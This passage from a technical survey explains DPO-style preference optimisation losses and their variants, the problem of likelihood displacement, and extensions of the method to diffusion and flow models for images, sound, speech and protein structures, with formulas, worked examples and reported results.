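In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens account for the fall by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and measuring how much each token's log-probability changed. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer typically fell by about 10. A fall of that size in one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less probable if the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. Low-probability tokens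 are the most prone to these large falls because the gradient of a logarithm is inversely proportional to the probability.

This may explain why a model can write better answers while the recorded probability of good answers falls. It doesn't mean every fall is harmless, because the refusal experiment measured what the models actually wrote.

### Why an output that always wins has no finite target

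Displacement concerns the level of the two probabilities. The DPO loss also has no natural limit on the distance between them, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed. If a share p of people prefer y_w to y_l, the ideal DPO policy satisfies

π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β),

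in the form given by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. When p = 0.9, the last factor is 9 for β = 1 and about 3.5 billion for β = 0.1. When p = 1, the denominator is zero and the factor is infinite for every β. The ideal policy then never produces y_l, however strongly β is supposed to hold it to the reference policy.

People rarely agree completely about which output is better, but they can easily appear to in a dataset. If 80% of people prefer an output, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't show any disagreement about that pair.

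Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible outputs and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO ended with all the probability on the top output at every β they tried. In another dataset, an output that never won a comparison lost all its probability.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that RLHF overfits less than DPO because reward models tend to underfit. A reward model would need infinite scores to fit unanimous labels perfectly, but real ones produce finite scores, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

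Large models don't train for long enough to reach the infinite limit. At a margin of 5, the weight in DPO's gradient is below 0.01, so the margin grows slowly from there. To reach that margin, the log ratios must also differ by 50 when β = 0.1, compared with 5 when β = 1. So β still affects how far the policy moves in a run of ordinary length.

Adding tied pairs to the training data is one way to restrain DPO, since p = 0.5 makes the factor 1. When Chen and colleagues added pairs of nearly equal quality to training sets for translation and summarisation, the policies stayed closer to the reference policy but produced worse translations and summaries.

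### The finite target in IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy, changes the quantity that the policy maximises. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's reward corresponds to the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. IPO uses the probability of beating an output drawn at random from the data, which cannot exceed 1, and keeps the KL penalty. The algebra from the derivation of DPO then gives

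h = [P(y_w beats a random output) − P(y_l beats a random output)] / β,

where h is the difference between the two log ratios.

Suppose the data contain two outputs in equal numbers and one always wins. It beats a random draw three quarters of the time, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and the other output wins one quarter of the time. The best value of h is therefore 0.5/β. For recorded pairs, the loss becomes

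L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, and the loss rises again if h exceeds it. If the reference policy gives both outputs equal probability, the optimal IPO policy produces the winner 99% of the time for β = 0.1, 62% for β = 1 and 51% for β = 10. The optimal DPO policy produces the winner 100% of the time in all three cases.

IPO constrains only the difference, so it does not prevent both samples from losing probability. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments with IPO and found similar displacement. The original evidence for IPO came only from problems with a few possible outputs.

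### Extra terms for the preferred sample

The most direct way to prevent displacement is to add a supervised term that rewards a high probability for the preferred sample:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y_w | x)

The constant λ sets the strength of the extra term, which never stops pushing. DPO-Positive, Pal and colleagues' method, applies a penalty only when the preferred sample has become less probable than it was under the reference policy:

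L = −log σ(β[h − λ max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_w | x))])

*SynPO* (2025) describes the effect as an incentive for every token towards the preferred output. In the last row of the first table, the preferred sample's log-probability falls by 3. With λ = 2, the penalty reduces h from 7 to 1 and raises the loss from 0.403 to 0.644.

### A separate term for each sample

Other methods replace the margin with one term for the preferred sample and another for the dispreferred one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) was designed for outputs that have a good or bad label but no partner. In the following formulas, r̂ is the implicit reward, with r̂_w for the preferred and r̂_l for the dispreferred sample. The KTO losses are

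good output: λ_w [1 − σ(r̂ − z)]
bad output: λ_l [1 − σ(z − r̂)]

The baseline z is an estimate of β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. KTO subtracts it where DPO would subtract the term for a second output. *SimPER* (2025) explains that λ_w and λ_l weight the two kinds of label, which is useful when one is much more common. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that KTO's gradients do not exactly follow its stated loss, which could affect convergence.

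The zero variant of anchored preference optimisation (APO-zero) needs pairs but has a similar form:

L = −σ(r̂_w) + σ(r̂_l)

With z = 0 and both weights set to 1, KTO's losses for the two samples add up to this plus 1. Because σ flattens at both ends, each sample affects training less as its probability moves far from the reference value.

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) adds a counterweight to the preferred sample's term:

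L = −log σ(r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_l)

The sum of the first two terms is lowest when r̂_w = log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the preferred sample would then be about a thousand times as probable as under the reference policy. The sum increases if the sample's probability falls below its reference value or rises far above this target.

### Length-normalised and weighted losses

SimPO and ORPO both train without a reference policy. The SimPO loss is

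L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an output. The loss continues to fall beyond the target difference γ, whereas IPO's target is a stopping point. *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns that developers can never train SimPO to convergence because it has no reference policy. The loss also doesn't prevent the preferred output from losing probability. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the rewards of both outputs declined during training with a close relative of SimPO.

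*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the ORPO loss as

L = −log π(y_w | x) − λ log σ(log [odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)]),

where the odds of an output are p/(1 − p). In practice, p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The supervised term lets ORPO combine SFT and preference training in one stage.

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) keeps the reference policy and the margin but changes how much each pair counts:

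L = −w(y_w) · w(y_l) · log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)

Each weight w depends on the output's average token probability under the current policy, and training treats it as a constant. Pairs that the policy is unlikely to generate count less, which makes a fixed dataset behave more like fresh samples from the policy. The weights also shrink if both samples lose probability, which may slow displacement, but the loss has no term that reverses it.

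The next table shows the values of several of these losses for the three cases from the start of the section. It uses β = 0.1, λ = 0.1 for the supervised term and λ = 2 for DPO-Positive. For SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 and both samples have 20 tokens. Only values within a row are comparable.

| Loss | Before training | Samples move apart | Both samples fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
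| IPO | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| SimPO | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DPO with supervised term | 4.69 | 4.00 | 4.70 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.644 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.173 | −0.157 |
| NCA | 1.386 | 1.247 | 1.288 |

The last four losses are lower when the preferred sample's probability rises and the other's falls than when both fall. But with DPO-Positive, APO-zero and NCA, the loss is still lower when both fall than it was at the starting point, so these three discourage displacement without preventing it.

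### Comparisons of the remedies since 2025

Preventing the fall does not reliably produce better answers. Im and colleagues compared several remedies on three models trained on UltraFeedback. Their own method, N-DPO, averages log-probabilities over length and adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two samples moves away from its starting value:

λ (log [(π̄(y_w) + π̄(y_l)) / (π̄_ref(y_w) + π̄_ref(y_l))])²

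Here π̄ is the geometric mean of an output's token probabilities. Probability can still move between the two samples, but the penalty discourages it from moving to outputs outside the pair. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores, followed in brackets by the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
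|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |
| SimPO | 26.3 (−3.3) | 26.7 (+1.1) | 5.2 (−0.7) |
| N-DPO | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

The supervised term and DPO-Positive gave lower chat scores than plain DPO on all three models. DPO-Positive preserved general abilities, but mostly by changing the models little. With the supervised term, Llama scored 4.1, far below the untrained model, possibly because the term makes a model imitate the dataset's preferred answers, which may be worse than what a strong chat model already writes. N-DPO improved on DPO in both chat scores and general abilities for every model, although Im and colleagues chose all settings using an earlier version of the same chat benchmark.

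Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found little difference between most of the losses on school mathematics. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers and compared DPO with 19 variants, including IPO, KTO, ORPO, DPO-Positive and a form of APO. Each loss had five runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average, and no variant was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest with 53.9%. With so few runs, a real advantage of a few points could have gone undetected.

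SimPO was significantly worse in this comparison, at 38.2%. On a model with 7 billion parameters, however, it was the best of five offline methods at 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%), KTO (80.2%) and SFT (76.4%). Li attributed the reversal to model size. The settings may also have contributed, because Li fixed β at 0.1 for every method, while Fan and colleagues used values of 2 and 10 for SimPO. SimPO is sensitive to γ as well. On pairs of similar quality, Fan and colleagues saw its win rate rise from 3% to 49% when they lowered γ from 6 to 1.

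Li did not test WPO or NCA. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that APO-zero and NCA raised the probability of preferred recordings, while DPO and WPO lowered it.

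## Extension to diffusion and flow models of images and sound

Every loss described so far uses the probability of a finished output, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model. In November 2023, Wallace and colleagues proposed Diffusion-DPO, which replaces the probability with the error the model makes when it removes noise. Much of the later work on images and sound builds on their loss.

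### A reward for the whole denoising path

A diffusion model learns from images with a known amount of added noise. If x₀ is the clean image and ε is random noise, the noisy version at step t is

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε,

where α_t shrinks and σ_t grows as t rises from 1 to T. The network receives x_t, t and the prompt c, and predicts ε. The squared distance between its prediction and the true noise is the *denoising error*. Generation starts from pure noise, x_T, and takes T random steps back to a clean image. In each step, the network's prediction determines the average of the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise.

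The probability of one complete path is a product of steps, much like the probability of a sentence:

π(x₀, …, x_T | c) = p(x_T) × π(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) × … × π(x₀ | x₁, c)

Diffusion-DPO applies the mathematics of DPO to denoising paths. In the version in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, the objective is the average reward of a path minus β times the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference policy's distributions over paths. The formula for the best policy, its inversion and the cancellation of the partition function carry over unchanged.

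The new objective, however, differs slightly from the original, because its penalty also includes differences between the paths two models take to the same images. *PRDP* (2024) proves that the path-based objective is never higher than the image-based one, so raising it raises a lower bound on the original goal. If the reward depends only on the finished image, optimising this bound loses nothing in principle, because the best distribution over paths changes how often each image appears but keeps the reference policy's mix of paths to it. A real diffusion model can only approximate that distribution, because it must start from fixed noise and take steps of a simple form.

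### From paths to denoising errors

People compare finished images and never see the paths, so the implicit reward of an image is an average over all the paths that could have led to it. The DPO loss is −log σ of the difference between two such averages. This loss is impractical because there is generally no simple formula for the distribution of paths that end at a given image, and that distribution changes whenever training changes the network. Each update would also have to process whole paths, of 100 to 1,000 steps each, for two images and two models.

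The next step moves the average outside the logarithm. Because −log σ is convex, the loss at an average margin is never higher than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). For example, if two paths have margins of 0 and 2, the loss at their average margin of 1 is 0.313, while the average of their losses is 0.410. Training on the average of the losses therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss at the average margin.

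The same inequality removes the need to process whole paths. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the log ratio of a path is the sum of the log ratios of its T steps. Training can pick one step at random and multiply its log ratio by T, which gives a looser upper bound.

The model's own paths to a given image are still unavailable, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes noisy versions of the image made with the formula for x_t. After this substitution, the loss is no longer strictly an upper bound on the original one. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, point out that these noisy versions do not follow the path the model takes when it generates an image.

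The steps are normal distributions with the same spread under both models, so the log ratio of a step reduces to a difference between squared errors. The final loss, written out in *AGFSync* (2024), is

L = −log σ(−s[(e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref)]).

Here e_w and e_l are the policy's denoising errors on the noisy preferred and dispreferred images, and e_w,ref and e_l,ref are the reference policy's errors on the same images. The scale factor s combines β, the number of steps T and a noise-level weight that developers usually treat as constant.

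Suppose s = 10 and the reference policy has an error of 1.00 on both images. During training, the policy's error falls to 0.90 on the preferred image and rises to 1.05 on the dispreferred one. The expression in square brackets is −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15, so the scaled margin is 1.5. The loss is about 0.20, down from 0.69 at the start.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* ends its derivation with a simpler expression that omits the logistic function. *AlignGuard* (2024), which uses the loss to make image models safer, keeps the function. Without it, the loss would have no lower bound, which is also a problem in unlikelihood training.

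As with text, training on fixed pairs doesn't require generating new samples. Each update adds noise to both images in a pair and runs the policy and the reference policy once on each. Because the noise and the diffusion step change with each update, developers can't simply compute the reference policy's values once and store them, as they can for text.

### Experiments on images

Researchers usually train on Pick-a-Pic v2, a public collection of users' choices between two generated images. *ToPO* (2026) follows Wallace and colleagues in removing ties, about 12% of the comparisons, which leaves 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. The models are usually Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) and its larger successor SDXL.

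Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, compared Diffusion-DPO with supervised training on the preferred images and with their own variant of the method. The table shows average scores on 500 test prompts from Pick-a-Pic. PickScore and HPSv3 are networks that predict which images people prefer. PickScore values are multiplied by 100.

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv3 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv3 |
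|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.75 | 3.71 | 22.29 | 6.66 |
| SFT on preferred images | 21.37 | 4.73 | 21.71 | 6.01 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.19 | 4.38 | 22.71 | 7.16 |
| Linear-DPO | 21.77 | 5.25 | 22.83 | 7.16 |

Diffusion-DPO improved both SD 1.5 and SDXL. For SD 1.5, supervised training did better than Diffusion-DPO on all six automatic scores and all three sets of prompts that Li and colleagues used, but for SDXL it made the images worse. *ToPO* reports the same order for SDXL, with PickScores of 21.5 after supervised training, 21.9 for the original model and 22.3 after Diffusion-DPO.

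The source of the images probably explains this reversal. According to *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Pick-a-Pic's images came from a fine-tuned version of SD 1.5 and a test version of SDXL. Both are stronger than the original SD 1.5, which can improve by imitating them. SDXL has less to gain from imitation, since many of the preferred images are worse than those it already generates, but Diffusion-DPO can still learn from the difference between two mediocre images.

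Self-play fine-tuning pairs each image in the dataset with one from the current model and always treats the dataset's image as preferred, so it needs no human comparisons. The 2024 study reported that this beat both supervised training and Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5. SD 1.5 is weaker than the sources of the data, so the result may not extend to stronger models.

These comparisons rely on automatic scores. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it may reward a model for learning that dataset's peculiarities. Preference labels can also come from AI models. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that a variant of Diffusion-DPO trained on AI feedback performed about as well as one trained on human preferences.

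### Rising errors and fading updates

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so likelihood displacement can occur here too. If the errors in the worked example rise to 1.05 on the preferred image and 1.20 on the dispreferred one, the margin is still 1.5 and the loss 0.20, although the model has become worse at denoising both. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows that as Diffusion-DPO training continued, the error on preferred images could keep rising while the margin improved, and the images became oversaturated or distorted.

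Kim and colleagues addressed the mismatch between artificially noised images and the model's own denoising steps. They trained one copy of the model on preferred images and another on dispreferred ones, then used the copies' noise predictions as targets instead of the noise actually added. Another version, which needs no preference data, uses the reference policy's predictions for the original prompt as the preferred target and its predictions for a deliberately degraded prompt as the dispreferred one. In controlled comparisons, targets from such pairs of models worked better than the usual targets, although the noisy images still came from the formula for x_t.

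Li and colleagues studied the size of the updates. As in DPO for text, training multiplies each update by a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. With a typical scale factor of 2,500, the weight starts at 1,250 and falls to about 17 when the margin reaches 5, which takes an error gap of only 0.002. Developers compensate for the large initial updates with learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸. Li and colleagues argue that the weight's rapid fall also stops training before the model has refined fine visual detail.

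Linear-DPO removes the scale factor from the size of the update and replaces the logistic weight with a linear one, equal to 0.5 minus a fifth of the margin and limited to values between 0.01 and 1. It also updates the reference policy during training, as a moving average of the policy.

The floor, rather than the straight line itself, makes updates last longer. The line reaches the floor of 0.01 at a margin of about 2.5, where the logistic function would still give 0.08. The new weight is clearly larger only beyond a margin of about 4.6, where the floor stops it from shrinking. Li and colleagues' tests support this reading, since a small floor above zero improved PickScore. The moving reference helped only when it changed slowly, and a faster one did worse than a fixed reference.

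### Flow matching

Many newer image models use flow matching instead of diffusion. In the common version, rectified flow, the noisy image lies on a straight line between the clean image x₀ and the noise x₁:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

The network predicts the velocity along this line, x₁ − x₀. If a pixel has the value 2 in the image and −1 in the noise, the correct velocity is −3 at every t. To generate an image, a sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities in reverse.

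This process normally adds no randomness after the initial noise, so each step has only one possible outcome. The derivation of Diffusion-DPO compares step probabilities, so it does not apply directly. Li and colleagues solved this by rewriting generation as a random process that has the same distribution of noisy images at every t. Each step follows a normal distribution, and the log ratios again reduce to squared errors. The loss is the same as before, with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

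Only the derivation requires the random process. Training still adds noise to the two images instead of using the model's own paths, and compares four predictions.

Li and colleagues tested the loss on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They considered Pick-a-Pic's images too poor for this model, so they trained on part of a newer dataset, HPDv3, with images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. They reported competitive win rates for Linear-DPO against the original model, supervised training and the flow version of Diffusion-DPO. They measured these win rates with HPSv3, which comes from the same project as the training data, so the results need confirmation from human raters.

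Their paper describes earlier preference methods as limited to diffusion models. But TangoFlux had combined flow matching with a DPO-style loss for sound in 2024, and *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* did the same for video in 2025.

### Text-to-sound models

A text-to-sound model generates clips from descriptions such as "a dog barks, then a car drives past". These models commonly leave out an event or put events in the wrong order. In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024) used Diffusion-DPO to reduce such mistakes in Tango, an existing diffusion model. Tango works on a compressed spectrogram, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. A separate network turns the result into a waveform.

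No large set of human comparisons was involved. Majumder and colleagues built a dataset called Audio-alpaca from Tango's own clips and a network called CLAP, which scores how well a clip matches a description. They grouped the captions in AudioCaps, a collection of described sounds, into 200 clusters by meaning and took 70 from each, for a total of 14,000. They then made pairs in three ways:

- Tango generated four clips from the same caption. The clip with the highest CLAP score became the preferred sample, and each of the other three became a dispreferred one. In some sets, the four clips used 5, 25, 50 and 100 denoising steps, so some were noisier than others.
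- GPT-4 wrote five altered versions of each caption that stayed close to the original in meaning. Tango generated a clip from each version, and this became the dispreferred sample for the original caption.
- For captions with words such as "before", "after" or "while", GPT-4 changed the order of events, added an event or removed one. Tango again generated the dispreferred clip from the altered caption.

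In the pairs with altered captions, the preferred clip was the one generated from the original caption. Majumder and colleagues kept such a pair only if CLAP also gave that clip the higher score. The label therefore did not depend on CLAP alone, which is useful if CLAP fails to detect a change in the order of events. Labels based on the captions alone can also be wrong, because Tango's output may fail to reflect the alteration or may not match the original caption.

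A final filter set separate minimum CLAP scores for the preferred and dispreferred clips, and a minimum gap between the two scores. The minimum for dispreferred clips removed those unrelated to the caption, which would be easy to tell apart from good clips and would teach the model little about the mistakes it tends to make.

The resulting model, Tango 2, did better than Tango and another diffusion model, AudioLDM2, in both automatic and human evaluations. The improvement required no new recordings, because the captions came from data on which Tango had already trained. The information in the pairs came partly from two other models, GPT-4 and CLAP.

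TangoFlux, released later in 2024, generates several clips for each description and ranks them with CLAP, without using altered captions. It repeats this in rounds, so each set of pairs comes from a recent version of the model, but the rankings depend on CLAP alone.

### Speech from a language model with a diffusion head

The speech systems described at the start turn audio into discrete tokens. *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies DPO to DiTAR, which represents speech as a sequence of continuous vectors. A language model processes the text and the vectors generated so far, and a small diffusion network produces the next vector from noise. This avoids losing detail to a fixed codebook, but the network no longer outputs the probability of a vector directly.

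Generating a clip of N vectors with T denoising steps each takes N × T random steps. Liu and colleagues' method, ARDM-DPO, treats these steps as a single path and follows the derivation of Diffusion-DPO, with the same bounds and the same use of artificial noise. The loss averages the denoising error over all the vectors in each clip and compares the averages for the preferred and dispreferred clips, so the two clips can have different lengths.

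The version of DiTAR used in the experiments had 0.4 billion parameters and had been trained on about 280,000 hours of Chinese and English speech. The first experiment was meant to make its speech less monotonous. For each text and voice sample from LibriTTS, an audiobook collection, the model generated 32 clips. The clip whose pitch varied most was labelled preferred and the one whose pitch varied least was labelled dispreferred, which gave about 256,000 pairs.

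The table compares the result with three alternatives on 38 test cases. "Best of 64" means generating 64 clips from the original model and keeping the one with the most pitch variation. Repeated fine-tuning trains the model in several rounds on the best of 32 clips, without dispreferred samples.

| Method | Pitch variation | Speaker similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.2 | 0.770 | 5.17% |
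| Best of 64 | 26.6 | 0.770 | 4.93% |
| Repeated fine-tuning, last round | 20.1 | 0.756 | 5.99% |
| ARDM-DPO, 200 steps | 29.2 | 0.765 | 3.73% |

With one clip per text, ARDM-DPO doubled the pitch variation, exceeding what the original model achieved with 64 clips. It also stayed closer to the original model than repeated fine-tuning did, with a divergence of 0.010 compared with 0.237. The lower word error rate was a side effect, since the preference pairs were chosen without regard to errors.

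Pitch variation is only a rough measure of expressiveness, so Liu and colleagues also asked 20 listeners to compare clips. The listeners found the trained model more expressive in 84.7% of comparisons. It did worse on naturalness, where it lost 13.5% of comparisons, won 5% and tied the rest. It also did worse on similarity to the target voice, where it lost 16.9% and won 13.6%.

Training had to stop early. The best model had trained on about 205,000 pairs, at 1,024 per step, which is less than one pass through the dataset. Speaker similarity fell steadily throughout training at every β that Liu and colleagues tried. Livelier speech does not explain this loss, because the original model's most varied clips were just as similar to the target voice as its average clips. Denoising errors also rose on both preferred and dispreferred clips, as they can in image models.

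The second experiment targeted long Chinese texts with repeated phrases, which often cause speech models to skip or insert words. The model generated 16 clips per text, and a separate recognition network estimated how well each clip matched its text. The best and worst clips formed about 430,000 pairs. On 400 difficult test sentences, the character error rate, the equivalent of WER for Chinese, fell from 8.37% to 6.32%. Generating eight clips with the original model and keeping the one the recognition network scored highest gave 6.79%.

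This time speaker similarity hardly changed, going from 0.711 before training to 0.712 after. Listeners rated 88.7% of comparisons as ties for naturalness and 94.3% as ties for voice similarity. Training was also much longer, at 9,000 steps, or about 21 passes through the data.

The two tasks needed very different values of β. The first used 200. In the second, a β of 400 or less increased errors within 300 steps, 1,600 worked best, and at 6,400 the model learned very slowly. A developer who reused the first task's β for the second might therefore have concluded that DPO harms intelligibility.

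### Few-step generators

By 2026, many image generators needed only one or a few network evaluations per image, whereas a diffusion model may need dozens. Some of them turn noise into an image directly, without a series of denoising steps, so they lack the per-step errors that Diffusion-DPO uses.

*FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses the speed of these models to estimate the missing probabilities from samples. For each prompt, the policy and the reference policy generate a small number of images, 12 each by default, from the same noise. A pretrained network converts these images and the two images of the training pair into vectors that represent their content. The probability of a training image under a model is estimated by averaging its similarity to each of that model's images, where similarity shrinks with distance (a kernel density estimate). The estimate is high if many of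 the model's images lie close to the training image. The four estimates, one for each combination of model and training image, then go into the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the reference policy's images have an average similarity of 0.2 to each image in the pair, while the policy's images average 0.3 to the preferred image and 0.1 to the dispreferred one. The probability ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and the difference between their logarithms is log 3, or 1.10. With β = 1, the loss is 0.29. Gradients flow back through the policy's generated images and move them towards the preferred image.

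Lee and colleagues proved that this loss approaches the true DPO loss as the number of samples grows and the kernel narrows. On a one-dimensional problem, where such estimates are easy, four types of generator came very close to the theoretically optimal distribution. The proof has little bearing on training with 12 images, because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, and image vectors have many. In practice, the method probably works by pulling generated images towards preferred content, without measuring probabilities accurately.

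Even so, it gave good results with Pick-a-Pic data. In a study with 80 prompts, people rated images that SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, generated before and after training.

| Training | Match to prompt | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| PSO | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| DrPO | 3.70 | 3.16 |
| FestDPO | 4.20 | 3.86 |

PSO and DrPO also train few-step generators on fixed preference pairs. FestDPO's automatic scores changed little when Lee and colleagues used 8 or 24 samples, or a different network for the vectors. The models must generate images throughout training, which is practical only because they are so fast.

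A few-step generator can also be an ordinary diffusion model with a better sampler. *D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) keeps the diffusion model frozen and uses the DPO loss to tune only the sampler's settings, which are the noise levels at which it takes its steps and how strongly each step follows the prompt. The sampler produces two images from the same noise, one with few steps and one with more, and the one with more steps is always the preferred sample. The loss replaces the log-probability with the distance between each image and the sampler's output. The method needs no human labels, and the preferred samples improve as the sampler does. But it assumes that more steps give a better image, and it can't teach the model preferences unrelated to the number of steps.

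### Protein structures

Since FestDPO needs only samples and a suitable measure of similarity, Lee and colleagues could also apply it to proteins. They used a model that generates protein backbones, the three-dimensional chains that determine a protein's overall shape. For each of two goals, they made 8,000 pairs from the model's own outputs and labelled them with a computed score. They used a network trained on protein structures to produce vectors that don't change when a structure is rotated or moved.

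The first goal was to increase the share of β-sheets, a common structure in which stretches of the protein chain lie side by side. Training raised this share from 15.3% to 29.5%, compared with 21.8% for DrPO.

The second goal was to generate backbones that a real sequence of amino acids could form. To test a backbone, one program designs a sequence for it and another predicts how that sequence would fold. The score is the distance between the predicted and intended structures, so lower is better. The average fell from 9.3 to 7.4 ångströms, while DrPO reached 9.0. Researchers commonly call a backbone designable only if the distance is less than 2 ångströms, so the typical output was still far from usable. For both goals, the trained models' backbones were also slightly less varied than the original model's.

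## First speech experiments, 2024 to 2025: real recordings as preferred samples

Text-to-speech has a ready source of preferred samples, because its training data consist of recorded sentences with transcripts. A developer can have the model speak a transcript and pair the result with the original recording. The recording counts as the preferred sample, so nobody has to listen to the two clips and choose between them.

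Human labels are especially hard to collect for speech. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that people can't judge speech tokens by reading them, that listeners judge clips inconsistently, and that their judgements are hard to gather at scale. Labelling the real recording as preferred also seems safe, since a person reading a sentence aloud normally sounds more natural than a machine.

### Self-play fine-tuning on text

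The idea came from self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which researchers developed for language models in January 2024 and later adapted for images. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a model generates answers and learns to distinguish them from the human-written ones in its training data. The improved model then repeats the process with new answers.

With the DPO loss, this procedure has a simple theoretical target. If the preferred outputs are recordings, with distribution π_rec, and the dispreferred ones come from the reference policy, Pan and colleagues' formula makes the best policy proportional to

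π_ref(y | x) × [π_rec(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^(1/β).

With β = 1, π_ref cancels and the best policy is π_rec itself, so the model would speak exactly as the people in the recordings do. A smaller β exaggerates every difference between the recordings and the model's speech, as it did with the bulleted lists, including unimportant ones such as audible breaths. Using a small β is therefore risky when the preferred samples are recordings.

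### The three rounds of SpeechAlign

In April 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to speech. In their system, a language model generates the first layer of tokens and a second model adds seven more. The second model was trained on tokens from real recordings, but in use it receives tokens generated by the language model. When they plotted the language model's internal representations of 1,000 sentences, the real and generated tokens formed two separate clusters. They wanted to close this gap with preference training.

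They took 50,000 sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. For each sentence, the first-layer tokens of the recording were the preferred sample and the language model's own tokens were the dispreferred one. The second model stayed unchanged. The loss in their paper has no β, which is equivalent to β = 1.

To check the labels, the researchers converted 100 pairs back into speech and asked people to compare sound quality and similarity to the target voice. The version with the recording's tokens won 71% of the comparisons, tied 21% and lost 8%. The labels were usually right, but people heard no advantage for the recording in 29 of the 100 pairs. Without the ties, the recording won 90% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.2. The training labels make the recording win every time, so they put no upper limit on the margin.

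The first round consisted of 2,000 updates with 128 pairs each. The improved model then generated new dispreferred samples for the next round. From the second round on, training used 100,000 pairs, combining the newest outputs with those from the previous round.

The table shows results for LibriSpeech sentences that were not in the training data. The system took three seconds of recorded speech as input and generated speech for a new text in the same voice. WER and speaker similarity are averages over ten runs, and listeners rated quality and voice similarity from 1 to 5.

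| Training | WER | Speaker similarity | Rated quality | Rated voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings, for comparison | 4.0% | – | 4.40 | 4.06 |
| SFT (starting model) | 7.2% | 0.87 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Continued SFT | 8.0% | 0.88 | 3.07 | 3.13 |
| Best of several clips | 8.0% | 0.88 | 3.40 | 3.70 |
| PPO | 7.1% | 0.89 | 3.60 | 3.87 |
| DPO, round 1 | 6.7% | 0.88 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 3.67 | 3.40 |
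| DPO, round 3 | 6.0% | 0.90 | 3.73 | 3.93 |

A WER of 6.0% may be close to the best this system could achieve. In the earlier test, the second model had a WER of 5.9% even when it received the recordings' own first-layer tokens. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the recogniser's WER on the original recordings was 3.4% in one and 4.0% in the other.

Continued SFT on the same recordings, without the dispreferred samples, increased the error rate. The improvement under DPO therefore came from the contrast between recordings and generated speech, not from further training on the recordings.

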